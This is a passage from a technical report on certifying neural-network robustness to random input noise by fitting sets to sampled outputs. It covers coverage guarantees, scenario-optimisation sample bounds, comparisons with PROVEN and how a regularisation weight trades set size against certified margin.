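# Tightness and validity of sampled output sets in robustness certification

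## What a set of sampled outputs can certify

Robustness certification aims to prove that a neural network's output stays acceptable when its input varies. Sometimes the input varies because someone has altered an image to fool a classifier, but often the cause is noise, as when a sensor measures imprecisely or a controller loses part of a signal. For random noise, an obvious approach is to draw many noisy inputs, run the network on each, fit a simple shape such as a disc or an ellipsoid around the outputs, and check whether the shape stays inside the region of acceptable outputs.

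Such a shape has two uses. An engineer can use it to estimate where future outputs will fall (localisation). If the shape also avoids the dangerous region, it supports a certificate, which is a guarantee that future outputs will be safe with at least a stated probability. A smaller shape is not always better for both uses. It can fall short in two different ways, one much more dangerous than the other.

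### Safe outputs and the safety level

A digit classifier f maps an image of a handwritten digit to ten scores, one per digit, and predicts the digit with the highest score. Random noise on the image makes the input a random variable X, so the scores f(X) are also random. The output set consists of every output f can produce under the allowed noise.

Anderson and Sojoudi (2021), in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, describe the safe outputs by a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Each output y has a safety level

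s(y) = aᵀy + b,

where the vector a and the number b fix the boundary, and y is safe when s(y) is zero or more. For a classifier the natural choice is the classification margin: the score of the true class minus the score of a rival. (The vector a then holds 1 for the true class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere, and b is 0.) If the image shows a 7, and the network gives 4.1 to "7" and 3.6 to "1", the safety level against "1" is 0.5. Ruling out all nine rivals takes nine half-spaces, which Anderson and Sojoudi handle one at a time, giving each an equal share of the permitted risk. They need no formula for the noise, only the ability to draw samples from it.

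*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) use the opposite sign from this report. They subtract in the reverse order, so a result of zero or more means failure.

### Three robustness levels

The worst-case level r* is the lowest safety level anywhere in the output set:

r* = inf { s(y) : y in the output set }.

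The infimum (inf) is the lowest value, or the limiting value if no lowest one exists, and sup is the equivalent for the highest value. If r* is zero or more, no noise in the allowed range can produce an unsafe output.

Replacing the true output set by an estimated set Ŷ gives the certified margin,

r̂(Ŷ) = inf { s(y) : y in Ŷ }.

The lowest safety level over a set is usually easy to compute. For a disc with centre c and radius ρ, it is aᵀc + b − ρ‖a‖, the safety level at the centre minus the most it can fall within the disc.

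The probabilistic level r̄(ε) involves no set at all. It is the highest safety level that the random output reaches with probability at least 1 − ε:

r̄(ε) = sup { r : P( s(f(X)) ≥ r ) ≥ 1 − ε }.

Suppose that under the noise, a classifier's margin is uniformly distributed between −0.02 and 0.98. Then r* is −0.02, so a worst-case analysis rejects the network, even though the network errs only 2 percent of the time. If a 5 percent error rate is acceptable, we can set ε = 0.05. Then r̄(0.05) = 0.03, which is positive, so the network passes. In general r* ≤ r̄(ε), and for a continuous network the two are equal at ε = 0.

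One reason not to compute r* directly is that it can take too much computation. The output set is generally not convex, so finding its lowest point is a hard optimisation problem. For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers by zero, exact verification is NP-complete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a verifier that always reaches a definite answer therefore needs exponential search in the worst case. The difficulty persists when the weights are randomly perturbed. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proved that, under a standard complexity assumption, no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every network after Gaussian perturbation of its weights, even with a single hidden layer.

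That theorem concerns the worst network an opponent could pick, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report running the winning verifier on 60,000 tasks from six image classifiers, with 1,000 seconds allowed per task. It ran out of time on only 2,994, about 5 percent, though on one network the share was 14.33 percent. These classifiers were trained to be certifiable, so ordinary networks of the same size would probably fare worse. Still, "intractable" is too strong a word for worst-case verification in 2026, at least on modest networks trained with verification in mind.

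The better reason is that r* is often the wrong quantity. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the input set contains every possible image, and r* is negative for any classifier that prefers the rival on even one of them. Webb and colleagues made the broader case with a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Perfect robustness is almost certainly unachievable there, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy the network, and most applications have some acceptable level of risk. Anderson and Sojoudi add that the International Organization for Standardization also says in its guide on safety that absolute safety does not exist and that the aim is tolerable risk.

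The gap can be large in practice. For two small digit classifiers, Anderson and Sojoudi computed the smallest per-pixel change that can cause an error, which averaged about 0.07 over ten images. Some input within a noise radius of 0.1 therefore typically causes an error. Yet their sampling method certified all ten images on both networks, using uniform random noise of that radius and ε set at 0.001.

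These guarantees do not protect against an adversary who chooses the input. The adversary needs only one bad point and can look for it in the thousandth of cases that the certificate leaves open. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents probabilistic robustness as a bridge between average-case and worst-case performance, which is fair for a training objective. For certificates, Anderson and Sojoudi's stricter view seems right. They treat random noise and hostile inputs as separate settings, and a guarantee against random noise may fail completely against hostile inputs.

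### Why coverage is enough

An estimated set Ŷ usually contains points the network can never produce, and it may leave out some that it can. Its lowest safety level still gives information about the network's safety if a new random output is likely enough to fall inside Ŷ. That probability is the coverage of Ŷ, and Ŷ is an ε-cover when its coverage is at least 1 − ε.

If Ŷ is an ε-cover, then r̂(Ŷ) ≤ r̄(ε). The proof takes three lines:

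1. Every y in Ŷ satisfies s(y) ≥ r̂(Ŷ), because r̂(Ŷ) is the infimum of s over Ŷ. So whenever f(X) lands in Ŷ, s(f(X)) ≥ r̂(Ŷ).
2. Hence 1 − ε ≤ P( f(X) in Ŷ ) ≤ P( s(f(X)) ≥ r̂(Ŷ) ).
3. So r̂(Ŷ) is one of the numbers r over which r̄(ε) is the supremum, and it cannot exceed r̄(ε).

The certificate establishes only that when the certified margin is at least zero, r̄(ε) is also at least zero, and the network's output is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

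The argument depends only on the coverage claim and assumes nothing about the shape of Ŷ, convexity, or the network. The inequality holds in only one direction, so r̂(Ŷ) can be very low even when r̄(ε) is very high. For example, the entire output space is an ε-cover for every ε, but its certified margin is minus infinity, which is a valid bound but an uninformative one.

### Two layers of probability

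Nobody knows the coverage of a fitted set exactly. The set depends on the samples, and another draw would have produced another set, with another coverage. A guarantee about it therefore needs a second probability on top of the first. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, separate the accuracy of the prediction from the confidence in the sample. In the notation used here (they write β for δ), the guarantee is

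P( coverage of Ŷ < 1 − ε ) ≤ δ,

where the outer probability runs over the draw of the samples and the coverage inside it is a probability over future noise. Learning theorists call a guarantee of this form "probably approximately correct": approximately, because of ε, and probably, because of δ.

Suppose 100,000 laboratories each draw their own samples from the same noisy network and fit their own set, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. On average, at most one of those sets will cover less than 90 percent of outputs. Each of the others may still miss up to 10 percent of outputs without violating the guarantee. A laboratory whose set covers less than 90 percent can't tell this from the fit. If the method requires the set to contain every sample, all of that laboratory's samples will lie inside its set, as they will for every other laboratory.

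The confidence, 0.99999 here, is the probability that the procedure yields a set containing at least 1 − ε of the outputs, not the probability that the network is safe. Lowering δ makes the procedure fail less often but does not reduce the tenth of outputs that ε allows outside the set. A single new output falls outside the set with probability at most ε + δ, counting the randomness in both the sample and the noise, and at these values ε makes up nearly all of that bound.

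The δ comes from sampling, and there are ways to avoid it. Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, derive bounds on the output's cumulative distribution that hold with certainty and converge to the true distribution as the resolution increases. Their method requires some knowledge of the network's activation functions, whereas a sampling method can treat the network as a black box.

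### Two ways a small set goes wrong

Anderson and Sojoudi describe a toy network for which a good set gives a bad answer. The network has two inputs and two outputs, and replaces each negative input with zero. The noisy input is uniformly distributed over a diamond with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). The network leaves the upper half of the diamond unchanged and flattens the lower half onto the horizontal axis, so the output set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). An output is safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5, so every output is safe by a margin of at least 0.5.

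The smallest disc around the triangle has centre (1, 0) and radius 1, so it reaches down to (1, −1), half a unit past the line. The certified margin is therefore −0.5, and the certificate is withheld although the network is safe with probability one. The disc covers every output, but the margin depends on its lower half, which contains no outputs except along the diameter. The two authors got the same result when they fitted a minimum-volume disc to sampled outputs.

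A certificate can be false because too few samples were drawn. Suppose a network's outputs form two tight clusters, with 90 percent deep in the safe region and 10 percent well outside it. If an engineer draws ten samples, the probability that all ten come from the safe cluster is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. When that happens, the disc around the samples is small and the certified margin is large, so the engineer reports that outputs are safe with probability at least 95 percent, when the true figure is 90 percent. With 100 samples, only about one set in 38,000 would miss the unsafe cluster entirely. The number of samples therefore has to come from a theorem, not from how the plotted samples look.

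*Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport et al., 2025) fitted sets to simulations of a Duffing oscillator, a driven nonlinear system that can behave chaotically. On the paper's measure of size, a set fitted to 10 samples scored 0.57 and one fitted to 1,500 samples scored 1.54, so anyone judging by size alone would choose the first. The paper then tested both sets on fresh samples (a holdout set). The best guarantee it could give was that the small set misses at most 77.6 percent of outcomes and the larger one at most 1.8 percent. The paper issued no false certificate because it ran this test, but attaching ε = 0.05 to the small set would have produced one.

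An engineer can tell when a certificate has been withheld because the certified margin is negative. They can then try another shape for the set, although a negative margin may also mean that the network really is unsafe. A false certificate, however, looks the same as a true one, and the engineer cannot detect the error from the samples used to fit the set.

"Tight" and "valid" are therefore separate properties. A set is tight when it is small, and valid when it is an ε-cover. Three discs for the toy network show how little area settles:

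| Disc | Area | Certified margin | Coverage | Outcome at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| centre (1, 0), radius 1 | 3.14 | −0.50 | 100% | certificate withheld |
| centre (1, 1), radius √2 | 6.28 | 0.09 | 100% | true certificate |
| centre (1, 0.5), radius 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 32% | false certificate |

The smallest disc has the best margin but is not a valid cover, because it misses some outputs. Those outputs happen to be safe, so its safety claim is true by luck, but its claim about where outputs fall is false. In the two-clump example, both claims are false. Only the largest disc supports a true certificate, though large size alone is not enough. A disc of radius 100 around (1, 0) covers every output but certifies nothing. Moving that disc to (1, 200) gives it a very large margin, but it then contains none of the outputs. The half-space of all outputs with safety level at least r̄(ε) has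 the best certified margin of any valid set, exactly r̄(ε), but it has infinite area and is nearly useless for localisation.

### One problem for both uses

Output-set estimation and robustness certification had grown up largely apart. Researchers in the first field looked for the smallest set that catches the outputs, with no safety boundary in view. In the second they bounded the chance of a misclassification, often without saying where the outputs lie. Anderson and Sojoudi, in work that first circulated in 2020 and reached a journal in 2022, put the two into a single optimisation problem. Over a chosen family of sets, it is to

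maximise r̂(Ŷ) − λ · size(Ŷ), subject to coverage of Ŷ ≥ 1 − ε.

The first term rewards a large certified margin, and the regularisation weight λ sets how heavily larger sets are penalised. Validity is a constraint, so a larger margin or a smaller set cannot make up for a loss of coverage. This constraint is generally too hard to enforce directly, so Anderson and Sojoudi instead require Ŷ to contain all N sampled outputs, a substitution known as scenario optimisation. Whether the 1 − δ confidence still holds depends on the family of sets and on N.

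## Choosing the family of sets and the number of samples

An engineer who wants a guarantee has to settle on a family of sets before drawing any samples. Anderson and Sojoudi describe a family by a list of p numbers, θ, and a function h that turns each list into a set h(θ). For discs in the plane, θ holds the two coordinates of the centre and the radius, so p = 3. The allowed lists form the parameter set Θ, which for discs means every list with a positive radius. The joint problem of certification and localisation then becomes a search over θ:

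maximise r̂(θ) − λ · v(θ) over θ in Θ, subject to P( f(X) in h(θ) ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here r̂(θ) is the certified margin of h(θ), and v is a convex function that grows with the size of the set. The next section discusses the choice of λ.

In optimisation, the coverage condition is called a chance constraint, and it is hard to handle even when every set in the family is convex. Suppose a network has one output, which is 0 with probability 0.9 and −10 or 10 with probability 0.05 each, and let ε = 0.05. The intervals [−10, 0] and [0, 10] each cover 95 percent of outputs, as required, but averaging their centres and radii gives [−5, 5], which covers only 90 percent. The centres and radii of the acceptable intervals therefore do not form a convex set, and a solver can get stuck on an interval that is only locally best.

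Scenario optimisation replaces the probability by samples:

1. Fix the family, ε and δ, and work out the sample size N.
2. Draw N independent noisy inputs x₁, …, x_N and run the network on each to get outputs y₁, …, y_N.
3. Maximise r̂(θ) − λ · v(θ) over θ in Θ, subject to y_j in h(θ) for every j.
4. Issue the certificate if the certified margin of the resulting set is zero or more.

For intervals, each sampled constraint is |y_j − c| ≤ r, which is convex in the centre c and the radius r, so the problem stays convex for any number of samples. The samples must be independent and follow the same distribution as the noise in operation. The constraints depend on the network only through its outputs, so its depth and width do not affect the number of samples N.

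### Why convexity matters

The samples constrain the fitted set, but the guarantee is about new outputs. In a convex problem, the samples can support such a guarantee because only a few of them determine the solution. A support constraint is a sample whose removal changes the solution, and a convex problem with p parameters has at most p of them. For example, the smallest disc around a thousand random points has three parameters (two for its centre and one for its radius), and two or three points on its edge determine it. Each of the other points, at least 997 of them, lies inside a disc that the remaining points already determine, which is good evidence that a new point will land inside too.

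Without convexity, the number of parameters does not bound the number of samples needed. Take a single output with a smooth distribution and the one-parameter family of striped sets {y : sin(θy) ≥ 0.99}. For almost any finite sample, however large, some large θ puts every sampled output inside a stripe, even though the stripes together contain less than 5 percent of the output distribution. This is why Anderson and Sojoudi require convexity. In the general non-convex case, no one can guarantee coverage before seeing the solution.

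Their first theorem gives three conditions that together make the sampled problem convex:

- **Allowed parameters.** Θ = {θ : g_i(θ) ≤ 0 for every i}, where each g_i is convex.
- **Containing a given output.** h(θ) = {y : h_i(y, θ) ≤ 0 for every i}, where each h_i is convex in θ for any fixed y.
- **Blending.** For any t between 0 and 1, h(tθ₁ + (1 − t)θ₂) ⊆ t·h(θ₁) + (1 − t)·h(θ₂). The right-hand side consists of all points ty₁ + (1 − t)y₂ with y₁ in the first set and y₂ in the second.

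The first two conditions make the constraints convex. The blending condition makes the certified margin concave, as a maximisation requires. Under this condition, we can write any y in the set for the blended parameters as ty₁ + (1 − t)y₂, so its safety level is t·s(y₁) + (1 − t)·s(y₂), which is at least t·r̂(θ₁) + (1 − t)·r̂(θ₂). This bound holds for every y in the set, so it also holds for the lowest safety level.

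Several methods work around this requirement. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) compares the scenario approach with one based on VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly a family can separate points. The VC approach allows more general families but typically needs more samples. *SAVER* (2024), a Python toolbox, starts from a given set and optimises only how far to expand it, which is a convex problem in one variable even if the set is not convex. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) bounds the risk of one class of non-convex problems by the risk of a related convex one. A later section describes another option, measuring a set's coverage after fitting it.

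### Balls, ellipsoids and half-spaces

Balls satisfy all three conditions, whichever norm defines them. Every point in a ball with centre c and radius r has the form y = c + rz with ‖z‖ ≤ 1, so its safety level is

s(y) = b + aᵀc + r·aᵀz.

Only the last term varies within the ball. Its lowest value is −r‖a‖*, where the dual norm ‖a‖* = sup{aᵀz : ‖z‖ ≤ 1} is the largest value aᵀz can take over the unit ball. The earlier margin formula for discs therefore extends to any norm:

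r̂ = b + aᵀc − r‖a‖*.

The objective is linear in c and r, and the sampled constraints ‖y_j − c‖ ≤ r are convex, so a standard solver can solve the problem.

The norm determines how much the lowest margin in the set falls for each unit of radius. For a classification margin, a has one entry of 1 and one of −1. The lowest margin in a Euclidean ball of radius 1 is then √2, or about 1.41, below the margin at its centre. For a cube that extends 1 in each direction, the difference is 2, because one corner combines the lowest score for the true class with the highest score for the rival class.

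Balls are a poor choice when the outputs form a long, thin cloud. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) illustrate this in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* by covering a line segment first with a disc and then with an ellipse. Suppose the segment runs from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and an output is safe when its second coordinate is at least −0.5. The smallest disc has radius 1, area 3.14 and a certified margin of −0.5. An ellipse with the same width and a half-height of 0.05 has area 0.16 and a margin of 0.45. As with the triangle in the previous section, the disc fails to certify the network because it includes empty space below the outputs. A disc with centre (0, 0.75) and radius 1.25 can certify the network, but its area is about 31 times that of the ellipse.

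The ellipse's advantage depends on where the unsafe region is. If the region were to the left of the segment instead of below it, the smallest disc and the ellipse would have the same margin, because both reach as far left as the segment.

An ellipsoid of fixed shape is a ball in the norm ‖y‖_Q = √(yᵀQy), where Q is a positive definite matrix. The dual norm is √(aᵀQ⁻¹a), the margin formula still applies, and p stays the same. However, the engineer has to choose Q. In a test on a small random network, Anderson and Sojoudi drew 291 outputs and used the inverse of their covariance matrix as Q, which aligns the ellipse with the outputs. That shape is sensible, but they then fitted the ellipse to the same 291 outputs. Their theorem assumes a family fixed before sampling, so strictly it does not cover this experiment. Estimating Q from a separate batch would solve the problem with little extra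 computation.

The optimisation could also choose the shape. With the centre c and a matrix P as parameters, the ellipsoid is {y : (y − c)ᵀP⁻¹(y − c) ≤ 1}. Containing a sample is then a convex constraint, but the margin b + aᵀc − √(aᵀPa) is not concave in P, so the theorem does not apply. Finding the smallest-volume ellipsoid around the samples is a convex problem under another choice of parameters, but it does not account for the safety boundary. The sets could also be flat-sided. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) uses a linear program to fit template polytopes, whose general form is set in advance, to sampled outputs.

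For certification alone, no family of sets does better than half-spaces. Any set that contains all the samples contains the least safe one, so its certified margin cannot exceed the lowest sampled safety level. The half-space {y : s(y) ≥ min_j s(y_j)} reaches that limit, so the engineer only has to run the network N times and take the minimum safety level, with no optimisation. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) presented this as a standalone method, and their later paper derives it from the general problem. A half-space whose edge is tilted relative to the safety boundary contains points of arbitrarily low safety, so the best one is parallel to the boundary and only its position is free. As before, the drawback is that a half-space localises the outputs poorly.

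### How many samples

Anderson and Sojoudi's second theorem says that if the sampled problem is convex and

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + p),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the fitted set is an ε-cover, and its certified margin is a valid lower bound on r̄(ε). For ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵, 2/ε is 40 and ln(1/δ) is 11.513. A disc in the plane, with p = 3, needs 40 × 14.513 = 580.5, so 581 samples. A half-space with a fixed direction, with p = 1, needs 501.

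These numbers are higher than necessary. For the half-space, the set can cover less than 1 − ε of the outputs only if all N samples miss the least safe ε of them, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^N. Solving 0.95^N ≤ 10⁻⁵ gives an exact requirement of N = 225, less than half the number the rule requires.

In 2008, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved the corresponding result for every convex problem with p parameters:

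P( coverage < 1 − ε ) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, p − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than p heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For the disc, it first drops below 10⁻⁵ at N = 324.

Their proof starts with problems that always have exactly p support constraints. Let F be the distribution of the probability α that a set fitted to just p samples misses a fresh output. Now draw m samples. A particular group of p supports the solution when the other m − p all land inside the set that the group determines, which has probability ∫(1 − α)^(m−p) dF(α). Exactly one of the C(m, p) possible groups must be the supporting one, so

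C(m, p) ∫(1 − α)^(m−p) dF(α) = 1 for every m ≥ p.

Only F(α) = α^p satisfies all of these equations, whatever the network or the noise. Integrating the same expression from ε to 1, with m = N, gives the binomial sum. The bound is therefore an equality for these problems, so no general bound can improve on it. Campi and Garatti show that problems with fewer support constraints can only do better. The smallest disc is one of these, because two points at opposite ends of a diameter sometimes determine it, so even 324 samples are slightly more than it needs.

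The number of samples grows with the richness of the family. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the two bounds give:

| Family | p | Simple rule | Binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space with fixed direction | 1 | 501 | 225 |
| Disc, or ellipse of fixed shape, in the plane | 3 | 581 | 324 |
| Ball in ten dimensions | 11 | 901 | 613 |
| Smallest-volume ellipsoid in ten dimensions | 65 | 3,061 | 2,085 |

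The ellipsoid needs ten numbers for its centre and 55 for its shape. A few thousand runs of a digit classifier take about a second, so a richer family of sets is practical there. The number of samples matters more if each one requires a slow simulation or a physical test.

The simple rule is safe but requires more samples than necessary. An engineer who has already drawn 581 samples for a disc can use the binomial bound to claim ε of about 0.028 instead of 0.05, at the same confidence. Both versions remain in use. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) gives both and offers the rule as a convenient closed form. The rule makes it easy to see that increasing coverage takes many more samples than increasing confidence. Lowering δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises the disc's requirement from 581 to 1,042, while lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.005 raises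 it to 5,806.

If only certification is needed, ruling out nine rival classes takes no more samples than ruling out one. One can record the lowest of the nine margins for each sampled output and take the minimum over all samples. This minimum is a safety level with one free parameter, so 225 samples are enough to rule out all nine rivals together. Anderson and Sojoudi's procedure instead gives each rival a ninth of ε and δ, so the binomial bound requires 2,461 samples per rival, even with half-spaces.

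### Comparison with PROVEN

A guarantee based on sampling can fail with probability δ. To assess whether sampling is worth this risk, Anderson and Sojoudi's 2022 paper compares the half-space method with PROVEN, which Weng and colleagues published in 2019. PROVEN first finds an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) that lies below the classifier's margin for every input in the noise region. It then bounds the probability that this function falls below a given level. The result holds with certainty, but the method requires access to the network's weights and noise that stays within a ball and is either Gaussian or independent across inputs.

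The main test used four digit classifiers with ReLU units. They had two or three hidden layers, with either 20 or 1,024 units in each. The noise was uniform, with a maximum change per pixel that the paper calls the radius. For each network, the two authors averaged the certified margins over ten random images, each against one randomly chosen rival class. They set δ to 10⁻⁵ and tried ε = 0.001, 0.1 and 0.25, which by the simple rule required 25,026, 251 and 101 samples. At ε = 0.001 the average margins included these:

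| Hidden layers | Noise radius | PROVEN | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 units | 0.01 | 24.51 | 14.11 |
| 2 × 20 units | 0.05 | −1.33 | 12.34 |
| 2 × 20 units | 0.1 | −42.09 | 10.25 |
| 2 × 20 units | 0.5 | −404.42 | −7.21 |
| 3 × 1,024 units | 0.01 | 68.87 | 36.86 |
| 3 × 1,024 units | 0.024 | 44.14 | 35.97 |
| 3 × 1,024 units | 0.05 | −111.09 | 34.32 |
| 3 × 1,024 units | 0.5 | −6,872.3 | 6.89 |

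PROVEN reports a larger margin than sampling when the noise is small, but its margin collapses as the noise grows, while the margin from sampling shrinks slowly. On the largest network, 25,026 samples took about two seconds on a laptop, compared with two and a half to three seconds for PROVEN.

Much of the collapse comes from PROVEN itself. The two networks with 20 units per layer are the small classifiers from the previous section, whose exact worst-case radius averaged about 0.07. Sampling certified them beyond that radius, but PROVEN's average margin was negative even at 0.05, where typically no input in the region causes an error. PROVEN uses an affine function that must stay below the network's margin everywhere in the noise region, and the gap between the function and the margin widens as the region grows and the network gets deeper.

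A test on linear classifiers, which the affine function fits perfectly, supports this explanation. Across 100 random models, PROVEN and sampling gave similar results at radius 0.1 (1.40 and 1.56, respectively), and both gave negative results at radius 0.5.

The rows for small noise are harder to interpret. The paper takes them to mean that PROVEN's bound is tighter there, but both methods should approach the clean image's margin as the radius shrinks to zero. On the smallest network, the sampled margins level off near 14.5, while PROVEN's is already 24.5 at radius 0.01. If taken literally, PROVEN's figure means that at least 99.9 percent of noisy outputs have margins above about 24.5, yet the lowest of only 101 sampled margins averaged 14.28. The two columns may be based on different rivals or scales. That might explain the rows where PROVEN leads, but it can't explain a fall from 69 to −6,872.

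The averages also hide some failures. On the largest network at radius 0.5, the method certified only eight of the ten images, even though the average sampled margin was high, at 6.89.

Anderson and Sojoudi's earlier version of the comparison searched for the largest radius each method could certify. On the ReLU networks, the radii certified by sampling were 7.2 to 44 times as large as PROVEN's. The search repeatedly halves an interval of candidate radii and tests each new candidate with new samples. Each test can fail with probability δ, so a search with 15 steps has a total failure probability of up to 15δ, not δ as the paper states. At δ = 10⁻⁵ the difference hardly matters, because the total is still at most 0.00015.

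PROVEN is no longer the state of the art among methods that analyse the network's weights. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) describes it as the most scalable of the earlier analytical methods, but incomplete, meaning that it can fail to verify a true statement. *BaB-prob* splits the problem in two according to whether the input to a chosen ReLU unit is negative. That unit is exactly linear within each half, so the affine bounds get tighter, and the method keeps splitting until it can decide. The paper proves that the method is complete for ReLU networks and reports that it outperforms the existing approaches tested when the input has medium or high dimension. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) keeps the affine bounds but uses samples to estimate the range of each unit inside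 the network. It certifies radii up to 3.31 times as large as PROVEN's, with confidence of at least 99 percent. Much of PROVEN's collapse therefore comes from relying on a single loose affine bound, and the 2022 comparison shouldn't count against analytical methods in general.

Using samples to fit an affine function doesn't help much either. DeepPAC, another sampling method, uses scenario optimisation to fit an affine approximation to the margin over the whole input region. This takes many more parameters than the half-space, because the function needs a coefficient for every input and every rival. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, DeepPAC's version of the simple rule requires about 283,000 samples at ε = 0.05, against 501 for the half-space. Anderson and Sojoudi therefore compared the methods on a small network with two inputs. The two methods gave similar margins for small noise,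 but at radius 0.4 only the half-space method still certified the network on average.

All of these comparisons use half-spaces, the family that gives the least information about where the outputs are. They are good evidence for taking the minimum of many sampled margins, but they don't show that a ball or an ellipsoid would certify the same noise levels.

### Replacing the deep layers

When a network is very deep, running it thousands of times can take up most of the computing time. Anderson and Sojoudi reduce this time by keeping the first k of the network's K layers and replacing the rest with affine functions that bound the output scores from below and above. For each score, they use the lower bound if a higher score makes the output safer, and the upper bound if a higher score makes it less safe. The surrogate network f′ then satisfies s(f′(x)) ≤ s(f(x)) for every allowed input x, so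 if the surrogate is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, the original network is too.

The shortcut reduces the computation per sample by a factor of roughly k/K when the layers have similar widths, but it leaves N unchanged. The experiments used random networks with 3 to 25 layers, 250 units per hidden layer, and ten inputs and outputs, with 1,000 samples drawn for each network. Keeping a small fixed number of layers cut the sampling time by nearly two orders of magnitude, while keeping a number that grew with the logarithm or square root of the depth cut it by nearly one order of magnitude. The average margin without the shortcut was 0.1, and the paper describes the loss from using the shortcut as minimal and roughly constant.

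That result may not carry over to trained networks. The test networks had random, normalised weights and only ten inputs, while PROVEN's affine bounds failed on trained digit classifiers with 784 inputs. The shortcut also requires access to the network's internals, and the bounds usually require noise of limited size. Using the surrogate can lose a certificate that sampling the full network would have given, but it cannot make a false certificate more likely, provided the affine bounds hold for every allowed input. It would have saved little time on the digit classifiers above, where the full sample took about two seconds.

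## Weighing a small set against a large margin

In the objective r̂(θ) − λ · v(θ), the weight λ sets how much certified margin a reduction in size is worth. For discs with the penalty v = r², λ = 0.1 means that the optimisation trades at most 0.1 of certified margin for each unit reduction in r². λ affects only which set is chosen from those the samples allow.

### From λ = 0 to very large λ

At λ = 0, size does not count, so the optimisation maximises the margin over the family. For discs, the result is huge. If a disc's lowest-safety point stays on the least safe sample while its radius grows, the edge near that sample flattens, and eventually the disc contains all the other samples. Its margin then reaches the limit from the previous section, the lowest sampled safety level. By then the disc roughly approximates a half-space and gives almost as little information about where the outputs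 fall.

Setting λ to exactly zero also causes a technical problem. Once one disc reaches the limit, every larger disc touching the same sample does too, so the solution is not unique. If two different samples tie for least safe, no disc reaches the limit, because a disc can touch the line through them at only one point. The coverage theorem assumes that a solution exists, and scenario theory usually also assumes that it is unique. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026) note in *Scen-Opt*, which presents a software toolbox for scenario optimisation, that a strictly convex penalty with a positive weight guarantees uniqueness whenever a solution exists. For discs with the penalty r², any positive λ guarantees both existence and uniqueness. A solution exists because the penalty eventually outweighs any gain in margin, which keeps the radius finite. It is unique because two equally good discs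 would need the same radius, and a disc centred halfway between them could be smaller and better than either.

When λ is very large, the margin has little effect and the optimisation returns the smallest set that contains the samples. Anderson and Sojoudi point out that this limit recovers an earlier method by Devonport and Arcak for estimating which states a dynamical system can reach. That method does not account for a safety boundary.

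Between these extremes, raising λ can only shrink the set and lower the margin. Take two weights λ₁ < λ₂ and fit a set with each to the same samples, giving margins r̂₁ and r̂₂ and sizes v₁ and v₂. Each set is at least as good as the other under its own weight:

r̂₁ − λ₁v₁ ≥ r̂₂ − λ₁v₂,

r̂₂ − λ₂v₂ ≥ r̂₁ − λ₂v₁.

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(v₁ − v₂) ≥ 0, so v₂ is no larger than v₁. The first line then gives r̂₁ − r̂₂ ≥ λ₁(v₁ − v₂) ≥ 0, so the margin has not risen either.

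### A fixed λ cannot make the certificate false

The coverage theorem requires a convex problem with p parameters, a solution and enough independent samples. Changing λ affects none of these, and the problem stays convex because the term −λv is concave for every λ ≥ 0. A disc fitted with λ = 100 therefore has the same guarantee as one fitted with λ = 0.01. A badly chosen λ can prevent the engineer from certifying a robust network, but it can't produce a false certificate, provided the engineer fixes λ before seeing the samples.

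This protection depends on requiring the set to contain every sample. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, drop that requirement. They allow some sampled trajectories of a dynamical system to leave the estimated sets and charge a penalty, with weight ρ, for how far they stray. In their simulations with 1,000 trajectories, the sets grew as ρ rose from 0.5 to 5. Lowering ρ shrinks the sets by giving up coverage. This changes the guarantee, so they have to compute it after the fit from the number of trajectories on or outside the edge. Although ρ resembles Anderson and Sojoudi's λ in the formulas, changing λ does not give up coverage.

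Wooding and colleagues allow both kinds of weight in one problem. Their upper bound on the risk holds for any combination the user picks, because it too depends on how many samples the solution needed.

### The triangle, worked through

The toy network from the first section shows what λ costs. Its outputs fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), and an output is safe when y₂ + 0.5 ≥ 0. To keep sampling error out of the calculation, suppose that the samples fill the whole triangle. The best disc for a given λ follows in a few steps:

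1. A disc is convex, so it contains the triangle exactly when it contains the three corners.
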